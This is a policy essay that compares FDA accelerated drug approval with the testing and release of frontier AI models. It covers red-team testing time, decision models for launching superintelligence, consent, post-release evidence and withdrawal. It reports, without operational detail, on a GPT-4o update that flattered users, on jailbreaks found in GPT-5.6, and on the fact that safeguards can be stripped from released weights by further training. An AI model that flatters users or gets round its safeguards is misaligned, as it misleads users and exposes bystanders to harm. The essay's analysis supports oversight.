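By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Reuters reported that month that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denied it. It is too early to tell whether the speed did any harm. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved just before its deadline in 1999, was on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it over heart attacks and strokes. Avandia, approved five days later, got its black-box warning after eight years on the market.

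### From six months to a few days

AI developers set their own launch dates and can move them, so researchers have no shared deadline against which to compare their decisions. The best-known evidence that developers rush testing is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023, but gave testers only days with o3, a much more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

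A tester then working on OpenAI's models called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The evaluation organization METR said it had examined o3 before its release in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out stronger performance from the model.

Critics complained about which models OpenAI tested as well as how long it tested them. To learn how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can first give it extra training on the subject. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. It also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. A drug company that changes its pill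 after the trials has to show that the new version behaves like the old one, and it would be reasonable to ask the same of OpenAI.

The report relied heavily on unnamed sources, concerned models that OpenAI has since replaced, and did not show that a short test had let a dangerous model through. The two-month delay in finding GPT-4's abilities still suggests how much a test lasting a few days could miss. If testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months and an 8 percent chance in five days.

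Time pressure may also harm AI release decisions more than FDA drug approvals. FDA reviewers start with the results of finished trials, so a deadline limits only how long they can study them. AI testers have to produce their evidence during the testing period, so shortening it leaves them with less evidence and less time to think about it.

### Automation and smaller steps

OpenAI responded in 2025 that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In the example above, testers who worked ten times as fast would find the dangerous ability within five days 57 percent of the time, rather than 8 percent, but only if the automated tests could detect that ability. Running OpenAI's tests for longer would not have caught the flattery in its GPT-4o update, because none of them measured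 it.

Developers can also defend a short test by arguing that each new model is only a small step beyond the last, so most of what they learned about the old one still applies. Testers of GPT-4 had to work out what to look for, while later testers started with a list of things to check. This argument is reasonable for a modest update, but it is weak when the developer is advertising a large gain in ability, because the list is least likely to cover the new abilities.

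In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute quickly found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI's huge automated search had missed, which somewhat weakens the claim about automation. But the episode also suggests that a short testing period can be enough. The institute's success depended on who was testing and what access they had, and the testers might have found less in a month with a heavily restricted model.

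It is still hard to compare how much time outsiders get with models from different companies, because the published figures measure different things, and none measures how many days an independent tester had with the finished model. The 30 days in the White House's June order are a voluntary maximum for the government. The 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its public release are only the gap between two launches. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, but that could be a couple of weeks' work for a hundred people.

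### Data that would test the developers' reply

Developers could support their case by publishing, for each release, when outside testers got access, which version they received, how many people tested it and which safeguards were switched off. The most useful addition would be the date testers found each serious problem. If they found ten in the first week, two in the second and none in the third, stopping after three weeks was probably sensible. If they were still finding two a week when the model was released, the test ended too soon.

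A developer could also run a direct experiment, which would avoid the recurring difficulty in the FDA studies. It could plant known flaws in several copies of a model and randomly assign testing teams to spend either five or 60 days looking for them. Some teams could use only automated tools. The results would show how much automation makes up for lost time, though only for the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant.

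To study flaws nobody thought of, researchers would need to follow models after release, as Carpenter did with drugs. They could record every serious fault that users or outside researchers discovered, and check whether models tested for less time had more of them. They would have to adjust for the number of users, because a popular chatbot, like a popular drug, attracts more reports. They would also need to know how far each model had advanced beyond the previous one, because a company may run its longest tests on the models that worry it most.

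## What waiting costs and who bears the errors

Waiting for more evidence keeps bad products off the market, but it delays good ones too. Which effect matters more depends on how likely the product is to be good, how much it would help or hurt, how long the evidence would take, and how quickly someone could undo a mistake.

### A rule for releasing or waiting

Let p be the chance that a product is good, B its monthly benefit if it is good, and H its monthly harm if it is bad. Decisive evidence will take T months to arrive, and removing a bad product will take another R months.

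If the product is good, releasing it now gives people T months of benefit that they would otherwise miss. If it is bad, it harms them for T months until the evidence arrives, and then for R more until it is gone. Releasing now is better if

pBT > (1 − p)H(T + R).

Suppose p = 0.6, B = 10, H = 8 and T = 24. If the removal time, R, is three months, the expected benefit is 144 and the expected harm is 86.4, so releasing is better. If R is 30 months, the expected harm rises to 172.8 and waiting is better. For the same product, the better choice switches from releasing to waiting when R passes 21 months. Real removal times range from days for ChatGPT's flattering update to years for some drugs.

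An early release might also carry a 0.1 percent chance of an irreversible loss of 100,000, which waiting would avert. That would add 100 to the expected harm. Even with removal in three months, the expected harm would then be 186.4 against a benefit of 144, so it would be better to wait. But someone who put the chance at 0.01 percent would add only 10 and would still release. Everyday experience with the product could hardly show who was right, because the disaster would almost certainly not happen in either case.

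By this rule, short tests also seem easier to justify than long ones. If T is three months instead of 24, and removal still takes three, the benefit of releasing now is 18 and the harm is 19.2. A short wait gives up little benefit, while a mistaken release still does harm for three months after the evidence arrives. An AI developer that needs a few more weeks of testing therefore has a weaker excuse for skipping it than a drug company facing a two-year trial.

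The rule uses the same T whether the drug is released early or held until the trial ends. This favors early release, because companies have less reason to finish a trial once they can sell the drug. If a 24-month trial took 60 months after approval, the harm in the original example would be 201.6, and waiting would be better even with quick removal.

### Life-years gained from early cancer drugs

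Delaying a drug that works can deprive patients of many years of life. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates the life-years that patients could gain for each year of faster approval, if everyone eligible received the drug. For the breast cancer drug pertuzumab, the estimate for North America is 11,929 life-years, or about 1,000 for each month of delay.

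Most drugs do much less. The best-known estimate for accelerated approval as a whole comes from a 2024 study by Ágnes Benedict and colleagues. Johnson & Johnson, which makes cancer drugs, paid for the study and summarizes it in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. The study covered 69 cancer treatments with survival data, approved between 2006 and 2022. The researchers used trial results to estimate how much longer patients lived on each treatment, then combined this with the number of patients who took it.

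*The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024), a commentary from the industry-backed National Pharmaceutical Council, reports an estimate that earlier access gave about 911,000 patients 263,000 extra years of life, or about three and a half months each. Under other assumptions, the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years, or two to five months per patient.

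*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) criticized this study for excluding 47 percent of eligible drug uses, relying on a private database, and including survival data from nonrandomized studies. But BioCentury's *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024) called the total "almost certainly an underestimate".

Naci and colleagues made their own estimate for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, based on 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 178,700 Medicare patients got early access and gained some 76,000 years of life in total. The average gain was about five months per patient, more than in the industry-funded study.

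In both studies, then, early access lengthened lives on average, but the benefit varied widely by drug use. Three drug uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain in the Medicare study. Forty-one of the 90 uses produced no gain, and four appeared to shorten lives. About 48 percent of the patients took a drug for a use with no survival benefit.

Estimates of the benefit of early access can differ widely, even for a single disease. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a conference study, estimates a gain of nearly 160,000 life-years among 233,000 breast cancer patients, or about eight months each. Naci and colleagues found a gain of 1,648 life-years among 31,000 breast cancer patients on Medicare, or 19 days each. The studies covered different patients and drugs, but a gap this wide suggests that the choice of method matters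 a lot.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, a study in *JAMA*, counted approved uses of drugs instead of life-years. In 19 of the 46 uses with more than five years of follow-up, the drug had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. Patterson and colleagues reply that such a drug may still work, since these trials often compare it with an existing treatment and enroll patients who are less sick than those it was first approved for. This is a reasonable defense of the drugs, but a patient who already has an equally good treatment gains little from early access to another.

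None of these estimates is complete. Naci and colleagues left out harm from side effects and counted survival gains even when they could have been due to chance. They also compared early access with waiting for regular approval. If companies would have finished their trials sooner without accelerated approval, early access gained patients less time than estimated.

On survival alone, accelerated approval for cancer drugs seems to have been worthwhile, mostly because of a few excellent drugs. The FDA could not know in advance exactly which drugs those would be, but some signs can help. For *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts. The interviewees thought a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign, and that using accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after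 weak clinical results was a bad one. Eteplirsen had a tiny effect on its surrogate, and Aduhelm's approval looked like a salvage. A regulator that rejected such drugs could probably keep most of the life-years gained while approving fewer useless drugs.

### How many useless drugs to accept

Drug trials usually allow a useless drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that limit should be if the aim is to minimize the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting good ones. It weights the two errors using national data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

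An earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), reported an optimal threshold of 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, about eleven times the usual limit of 2.5 percent. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly, so rejecting a good drug harms them far more than approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than the usual limit. On this view, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

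People who make the economic case for more speed usually mention only the first half of that result. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), from a free-market think tank, cites the paper as evidence that the FDA is far too conservative. It argues that the victims of a bad drug make the news, while people who die waiting for a good one are in an "invisible graveyard". This bias is plausible, but it does not explain why the threshold for prostate cancer should be stricter.

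Applying 27.9 percent could also let through more useless drugs than good ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of 1,000 drugs work. About 251 useless drugs would pass, alongside at most 100 good ones, so more than 70 percent of the drugs that passed would be useless. A dying patient might still accept those odds for one drug, but doctors would have to choose among hundreds of drugs without knowing which ones worked, and insurers would have to pay for them all.

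UCLA Anderson Review describes a later model that matches the risk of a failed drug to patients' needs, so that people who had run out of treatments could try drugs that newly diagnosed patients might find too risky. The FDA has been slower to give up the conventional limit on false approvals. Its January 2026 guidance covers Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, but the first method it proposes still calibrates the trial to that limit. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticizes this choice.

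### Humanity as a surgical patient

AI systems have no confirmatory trials, so researchers can't calculate life-years from them after the fact. The closest counterparts to such calculations are theoretical models of a much bigger decision, whether and when to build AI that could transform the world or end it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He points out that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and aging, many people would die during a delay who could have been saved.

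His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and raise that average to about 1,400 years, while a failed launch would kill everybody at once. An immediate launch increases life expectancy unless the risk of failure exceeds 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. The limit is this high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

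Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Suppose it starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay cuts the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the delay also deprives about 2 percent of the population of their chance of a long life. The two effects nearly cancel, so the best delay under Bostrom's formula is only eight months. If the risk started at 50 percent, the best delay would be more than nine years.

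In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research would progress fastest just after developers had a system capable enough to launch, because they could then study the system itself. He therefore tends to favor reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

He also models safety tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This policy is better than fixing any launch date in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to let a bad result delay the launch.

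Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and the results change greatly if the aim is to preserve humanity's future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the delay. If that background risk were 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the best delay in the 20 percent example would be about 29 years instead of eight months. Waiting looks much less harmful to someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction, because extinction is far rarer than ordinary death.

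Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. A critic on LessWrong expected people to cite the paper's calculation in favor of acceleration, although it assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral viewpoint, which he would not necessarily endorse overall. The paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

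### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to become richer. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year of use but also carries a 1 or 2 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He calls these risk figures "completely made up".

In Jones's model, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth more than the growth gained by taking the risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the risk is 2 percent, it should stop at five times, a level the United States has already passed.

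How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists represent this rate with a number, γ, which is higher when the value falls faster.

| γ | Years of AI use at 1% annual risk | Consumption afterward, compared with today | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0 |
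| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

When γ is 1, every doubling of income makes life better by the same amount, so a one-in-three chance of extinction can seem worth taking. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today, so nobody should accept more than about a 14 percent risk of death to get it.

Jones finds an exception if AI also extends life. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, so large risks can become acceptable again. This brings him closer to Bostrom, so both arguments for taking large risks depend heavily on medical advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

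The blog post *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!" Jones's simple model also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden added this possibility in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

The table also shows why better testing would be very valuable. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is 1 percent and not at all if it is 2 percent. Developers have no test that comes close to telling those two risks apart.

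### Consent

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can refuse the operation, but one decision about superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people who wanted to wait.

Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than others. His formula implies that if a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with five years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years.

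Drug approval usually avoids this conflict. After the FDA approves a cancer drug, each patient can choose to take it or wait for better evidence, and Naci and colleagues note that patients differ in which they prefer. They also note that drug labels often don't make the uncertainty clear. When that happens, a patient's consent is less informed.

Some drug risks fall on people who had no say. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Children also bear the risks of treatments their parents choose. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that several children died after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

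Taxpayers and other patients also help pay for drugs. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion between 2012 and 2022, including $11.9 billion for uses with no survival benefit. Each life-year gained cost about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. The money might have done more good elsewhere.

The total is about $335 for each of the roughly 60 million people on Medicare over the whole period. That financial burden is real, but it differs in kind from a risk of death. Medicare could reduce it by paying less for drugs whose benefit is not yet proven, as Naci and colleagues suggest.

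Some AI harms affect mostly the user. An adult who knowingly chooses a flattering chatbot is in much the same position as a patient who chooses a doubtful drug, and can usually stop more easily. For these risks, clear warnings and a real choice can justify releasing a product on less evidence. OpenAI released its April 2025 update without telling users, so they had neither a warning nor a real choice.

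Other AI harms fall on people who never used the product. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, the patients cannot protect themselves by avoiding chatbots. Hiring software can wrongly reject an applicant who did not choose it and may not know the employer uses it.

When bystanders bear much of the harm, users can sincerely want a release that is bad overall. In the opening example with slow removal, the expected benefit was 144 and the expected harm was 172.8. If users received all the benefit but only a quarter of the harm, or 43.2, they would strongly favor release. Their enthusiasm would be good evidence that they expected to gain, but no evidence that the benefit outweighed the total harm.

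Bystanders do not automatically have a right to make everyone wait, though. People who would die without a cure have not consented to the delay, and a model that finds software flaws can protect hospitals as well as endanger them. Nobody can get permission from everyone affected, whether the decision is to go ahead or to wait. Users' willingness to take a risk should be decisive only when the risk is mostly their own. Otherwise, someone who is also accountable to bystanders should decide, especially since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

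A developer can also limit how many people an error would affect, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners. This provides some of the benefit early and exposes fewer people to a mistake, much like giving an experimental drug only to patients with no other options. Limited release protects bystanders only as long as the partners keep control of the model.

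## Whether the missing evidence arrives after release

Releasing a product on thin evidence is easier to defend if proof follows soon and products that fail are then withdrawn. Accelerated approval, which the FDA granted 278 times between 1992 and the end of 2021, depends on both. Half of those approvals converted to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years, according to an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. Another 13 percent were withdrawn, and 104 drugs, or 37 percent, still had unfinished confirmatory trials in 2022, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report from the HHS inspector general.

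Among the drugs with a final decision, about four had converted to full approval for every one withdrawn. The undecided ones may do worse, because companies have more reason to delay a trial when they doubt the drug works. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) gives a later estimate that 15 to 20 percent of accelerated approvals end in withdrawal after trials show no benefit.

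Of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late. The other 69 may have had no late trials only because their trials were not yet due. HCPLive describes a study, with data to September 2021, in which 46 percent of trials for cancer drugs and 93 percent of trials for other drugs missed their deadlines. By then, companies had completed half of the 54 late trials, typically about a year after the deadline.

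During a year's delay, people keep taking the drug and paying for it. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials. Some of that money presumably bought effective treatment, though nobody could say how much.

### Running a trial after sales begin

Patients who join a confirmatory trial must have extra blood tests and scans, and may be put in a comparison group that doesn't get the new drug. Once the drug is on sale, patients can get it from a doctor without that risk. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* names this as one cause of delay, along with small companies that never arranged funding for a second study. Some trials also become outdated while they are running. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment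 and drug ownership among the main causes.

Good trial results also add little to a company's sales. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, and his colleagues studied prescribing for 29 uses of cancer drugs. Prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval, but by only about one point after conversion to full approval. For most of these drugs, doctors had already decided whether to prescribe them by then. A company therefore finishes its trial mainly to avoid losing the approval, and it has this incentive only if it believes the FDA would withdraw the approval.

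The simplest remedy is to start the trial before approval. Among 93 uses of cancer drugs, companies verified the benefit in a median of 3.1 years if the trial was already under way at approval, and 5.5 years if it was not. Companies that plan ahead may be faster in other ways too, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. But a separate study found that trials begun after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start, which would account for much of it. Since the 2022 reforms, the FDA has been able to require an early start, and manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they mostly welcomed the change because it makes recruitment easier.

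Cancer drugs now seem to reach full approval or withdrawal sooner. One analysis compared 1992–2013 with 2014–2024 and found that the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years to 2.3, and the time to withdrawal from 9.5 years to 3.2. Some of that improvement may not be real, because a drug approved in 2020 has not been on the market long enough to be withdrawn after nine years.

### What full approval proves

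Some trials finish on time because they measure an easier outcome. In another study, Parikh and a colleague found that companies were more likely to submit their results on schedule, and to win full approval, when the FDA let them measure something other than survival or the time until the cancer grew.

The same thing happens outside cancer. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports on 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. Nineteen had converted to full approval, and ten of those conversions again relied on surrogate endpoints. In seven cases the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial. If a drug is approved for raising a blood marker, a second trial that measures the same marker confirms only that the drug raises it. Ian Liu, who led the study, points out that the FDA cannot order more trials after conversion, so patients may never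 find out whether such a drug helps them.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues report a similar problem with cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017 on evidence that the drugs delayed tumor growth. A third of those that later received full approval had not been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality.

Some of these drugs may still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug extends survival from 12 months to 18. If everyone in the comparison group switches to it when their cancer grows, and gains four months, that group will survive for 16 months. The trial will then show a gain of two months instead of six, and may be too small to detect it. Companies also often run confirmatory trials in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who live longer whatever they take. A useful drug might fail to show a survival benefit for either reason, but the same explanations could be given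 for a useless drug.

Sometimes the surrogate is accurate but the patient still doesn't benefit. Avastin received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay the cancer's growth. In later trials, patients given Avastin lived no longer than those who weren't, partly because more of them died from the treatment itself.

### Taking a drug off the market

The FDA has become much more willing to act on bad results. It withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. In most cases the company gave up the approval after the agency asked.

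Companies have fought a withdrawal only three times. Removing Avastin's breast cancer use took 11 months from the FDA's proposal, and removing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, took 30. Pepaxto, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first contested case under the 2022 powers and took seven months. That was faster than both earlier cases, but one case can't show how well the new powers work. The total time on sale is much longer, because the FDA has to see the trial results before it can propose a withdrawal.

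Confirmatory trials can also leave the evidence ambiguous. The FDA gave Ocaliva accelerated approval for a rare liver disease in 2016. By 2024, confirmatory trials had not shown that it reduced deaths or liver transplants, though patients taking it did better than untreated patients in a comparison using ordinary medical records. Some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug at the agency's request, about nine years after approval.

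Even with the new powers, the inspector general's office wrote in a 2025 report that the confirmatory trial, which it called the FDA's main guardrail, had been "limited in execution" (quoted in Pharmacy Times, 2025).

### Elevidys

Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys failed its confirmatory trial after the FDA had approved it. The treatment, which costs $3.2 million per patient, gives people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. In 2023, the FDA granted it accelerated approval for children over four who could still walk.

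The main trial, EMBARK, compared Elevidys with a placebo on a 34-point scale of movement. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points and patients on placebo by 1.9. The difference, 0.65 points before rounding, was about 2 percent of the scale and was not statistically significant.

Treated patients did improve on some secondary measures, including how quickly they could stand up and how fast they covered ten meters. Parents and patient advocates argued that these gains mattered to them, but the researchers had not designed the trial to support conclusions from those measures. If researchers compare a useless drug with a placebo on ten independent measures, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. The measures in EMBARK overlapped, so that figure does not apply directly, but this risk is why statisticians want the main measure chosen in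 advance.

The FDA accepted the families' argument even though the trial had missed its main target. In 2024 it upgraded Elevidys to full approval for patients who could walk and added accelerated approval for those who could not, which enlarged Sarepta's market.

Several patients then died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA, under new leadership, demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, without using the withdrawal procedure in its own guidance. Patients and their parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the agency let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, the group for whom Elevidys had full approval.

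Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticize how sudden the halt was. A formal withdrawal is slower, but it gives families a chance to object and to prepare. In the FDA's defense, liver failure can kill within days, so an agency that suspects a treatment of causing it should be able to stop shipments before holding hearings. But an abrupt halt followed by a quick reversal leaves people unsure whether either decision was based on evidence. The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models raised the same doubt.

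The halt also could not help the nearly 1,000 patients who had already received Elevidys, because a gene therapy, unlike a course of pills, cannot be stopped once it has been given.

By July 2026, Elevidys faced new competitors and falling sales, and Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). Other companies may take that as a warning, but Sarepta's troubles with investors are a poor substitute for a rule about failed trials.

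### Eteplirsen, ten years later

When Janet Woodcock approved eteplirsen in 2016, she relied on confirmatory trials to settle what the FDA still did not know. Sarepta missed the deadline for that evidence and was still selling the drug in April 2026. The head of one Duchenne charity promised in 2016 to support withdrawal if later trials showed that eteplirsen did not work, but no completed trial has yet shown this.

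The closest evidence comes from two related drugs. They also work by exon skipping, which makes cells pass over part of the dystrophin gene so that the cells can produce a shortened protein. The FDA had approved both drugs on similarly weak evidence. In November 2025, after delays, Sarepta published the results of the drugs' confirmatory trials. After 96 weeks, patients on the drugs were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo.

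A result like that can't rule out a small benefit. But accelerated approval requires the company to verify a benefit, and Sarepta had not done so. It still planned to seek full approval for the drugs. When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA is allowed but not required to use its fast withdrawal procedure, and after Elevidys a company could reasonably hope to avoid withdrawal.

The trials also weaken a common excuse for not having better evidence. Sarepta argued in 2016 that another placebo-controlled trial of eteplirsen was no longer feasible, but these trials kept some Duchenne patients on a placebo for almost two years.

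Insurers can demand evidence as well. After the FDA approved Aduhelm, Medicare said it would cover that whole class of Alzheimer's drugs only under a program that collects more data on patients. This gave companies a financial reason to provide more evidence, though critics correctly objected that Medicare was demanding proof the FDA had not asked for. Aduhelm has since left the market.

### Evidence after an AI release

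AI developers have adopted some of the same safeguards, but most of them rest on promises.

| Safeguard for drugs | Nearest equivalent for frontier models | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial | Anthropic's Risk Reports, every three to six months | The company's own policy |
| Reports of side effects | Anthropic's promise to report serious jailbreaks quickly to the government | An undertaking to the government |
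| Checks by outsiders | Auditors that six companies agreed to hire by the end of December 2026 | A nonbinding accord |
| Power to withdraw | Export controls, as in June 2026 | A law that officials had not been known to use this way |

The first row is the weakest match because a Risk Report has no comparison group. It may show that a model has become better at hacking, but it can't show whether a year of using a chatbot made people lonelier. To find that out, a developer would have to keep some volunteers on the old version for months and compare them with users of the new one. No law mentioned here requires such a study.

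Incident reports can arrive much faster than trial results and are good at catching dramatic failures, but they are bad at catching increases in harms that are already common. Investigators may trace a new kind of cyberattack to the model that caused it, but if a model slightly increases the number of people who become depressed, nobody will file a report, because each case looks like ordinary depression.

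California's SB 53 gives some promises to gather evidence after release legal force, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a developer's framework says it will test a model again after six months, the state can penalize it for failing to do so. But the developer decides what to put in the framework and can rewrite it later, whereas a drug company can't rewrite the FDA's conditions for its confirmatory trial.

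New York requires safety frameworks too. The European Union can already enforce the AI Act against the maker of a general-purpose model, but it can't yet enforce the postponed high-risk duties against someone who builds a hiring tool with that model.

### Hosted models and released weights

Whether anyone can withdraw an AI model depends mainly on where it runs. Most leading American models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore replace a model or switch it off for all users at once. OpenAI took about a day to undo the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. No drug company can recall its product that fast, because the pills are already in people's homes.

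Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can stop offering the download and post a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Those who want the dangerous ability will keep the old version, and they can remove its safeguards by training it further. Similarly, a gene therapy can't be taken back from a patient who has already received it.

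In the main example of the earlier rule for releasing or waiting, a release had an expected benefit of 144 and an expected harm of 86.4 if removal took three months. If bad copies stayed in use for five years, the expected harm would be 268.8, which exceeds the benefit. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore needs stronger evidence beforehand than one who will host the same model, at least for dangers that would persist.

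However, outside researchers can study published weights without the developer's permission, so evidence about the model may arrive sooner and be more independent. The model's benefits also last longer, because the company can't take it away from people who depend on it. A developer can get much of the advantage of outside research by hosting the model for several months and letting outsiders examine it thoroughly before publishing the weights.

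A developer that can recall a model quickly may still not do so. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o a day after users protested, and the FDA relented on Elevidys after families protested. In both cases, people were attached to a product that the developer or officials had reasons to restrict. Unfavorable evidence is harder to act on when more people already use the product.

### Utah's acne pilot

A regulator can limit that problem by letting the number of users grow only as the evidence does. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribes acne treatments. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from approved plans, and it can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026)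 gives the company's account of the stages:

- **First 100 patients.** Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
- **Up to 500 patients.** The system issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews every case afterward. This lasts at least eight weeks.
- **After that.** A doctor checks 10 percent of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a side effect or one that the system passes to a human.

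ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last check as weekly. In either version, the third stage could begin in late December at the earliest. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the system and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

These conditions are better than those for many accelerated approvals, because Nolla's targets were set before it started and more patients can join only after it meets them. The agreement target is also demanding. If the true rate at which doctors agree with the system were only 90 percent, it would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching the 95 percent target among the first 100 patients.

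The safety target is much less informative. If the system's prescriptions cause a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients will have one, and a 61 percent chance that none of 500 will. That risk of missing a serious reaction may be acceptable for acne creams, which doctors have prescribed for decades, but not for a new heart drug. In the third stage, if the system gives ten patients the wrong cream in a month, there is about a 35 percent chance that the 10 percent sample will miss all ten.

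Agreement with doctors is also a surrogate endpoint. It shows that the system prescribes what a doctor would, which is reassuring if doctors usually get it right, but it doesn't show that patients' skin improves. Nolla checks on patients every week and sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Without a comparison group, though, Utah won't know how many patients would have improved anyway. The company argues for the pilot by saying that people otherwise wait a long time for a dermatologist or go without, so the most useful comparison would be with people still on a waiting list.

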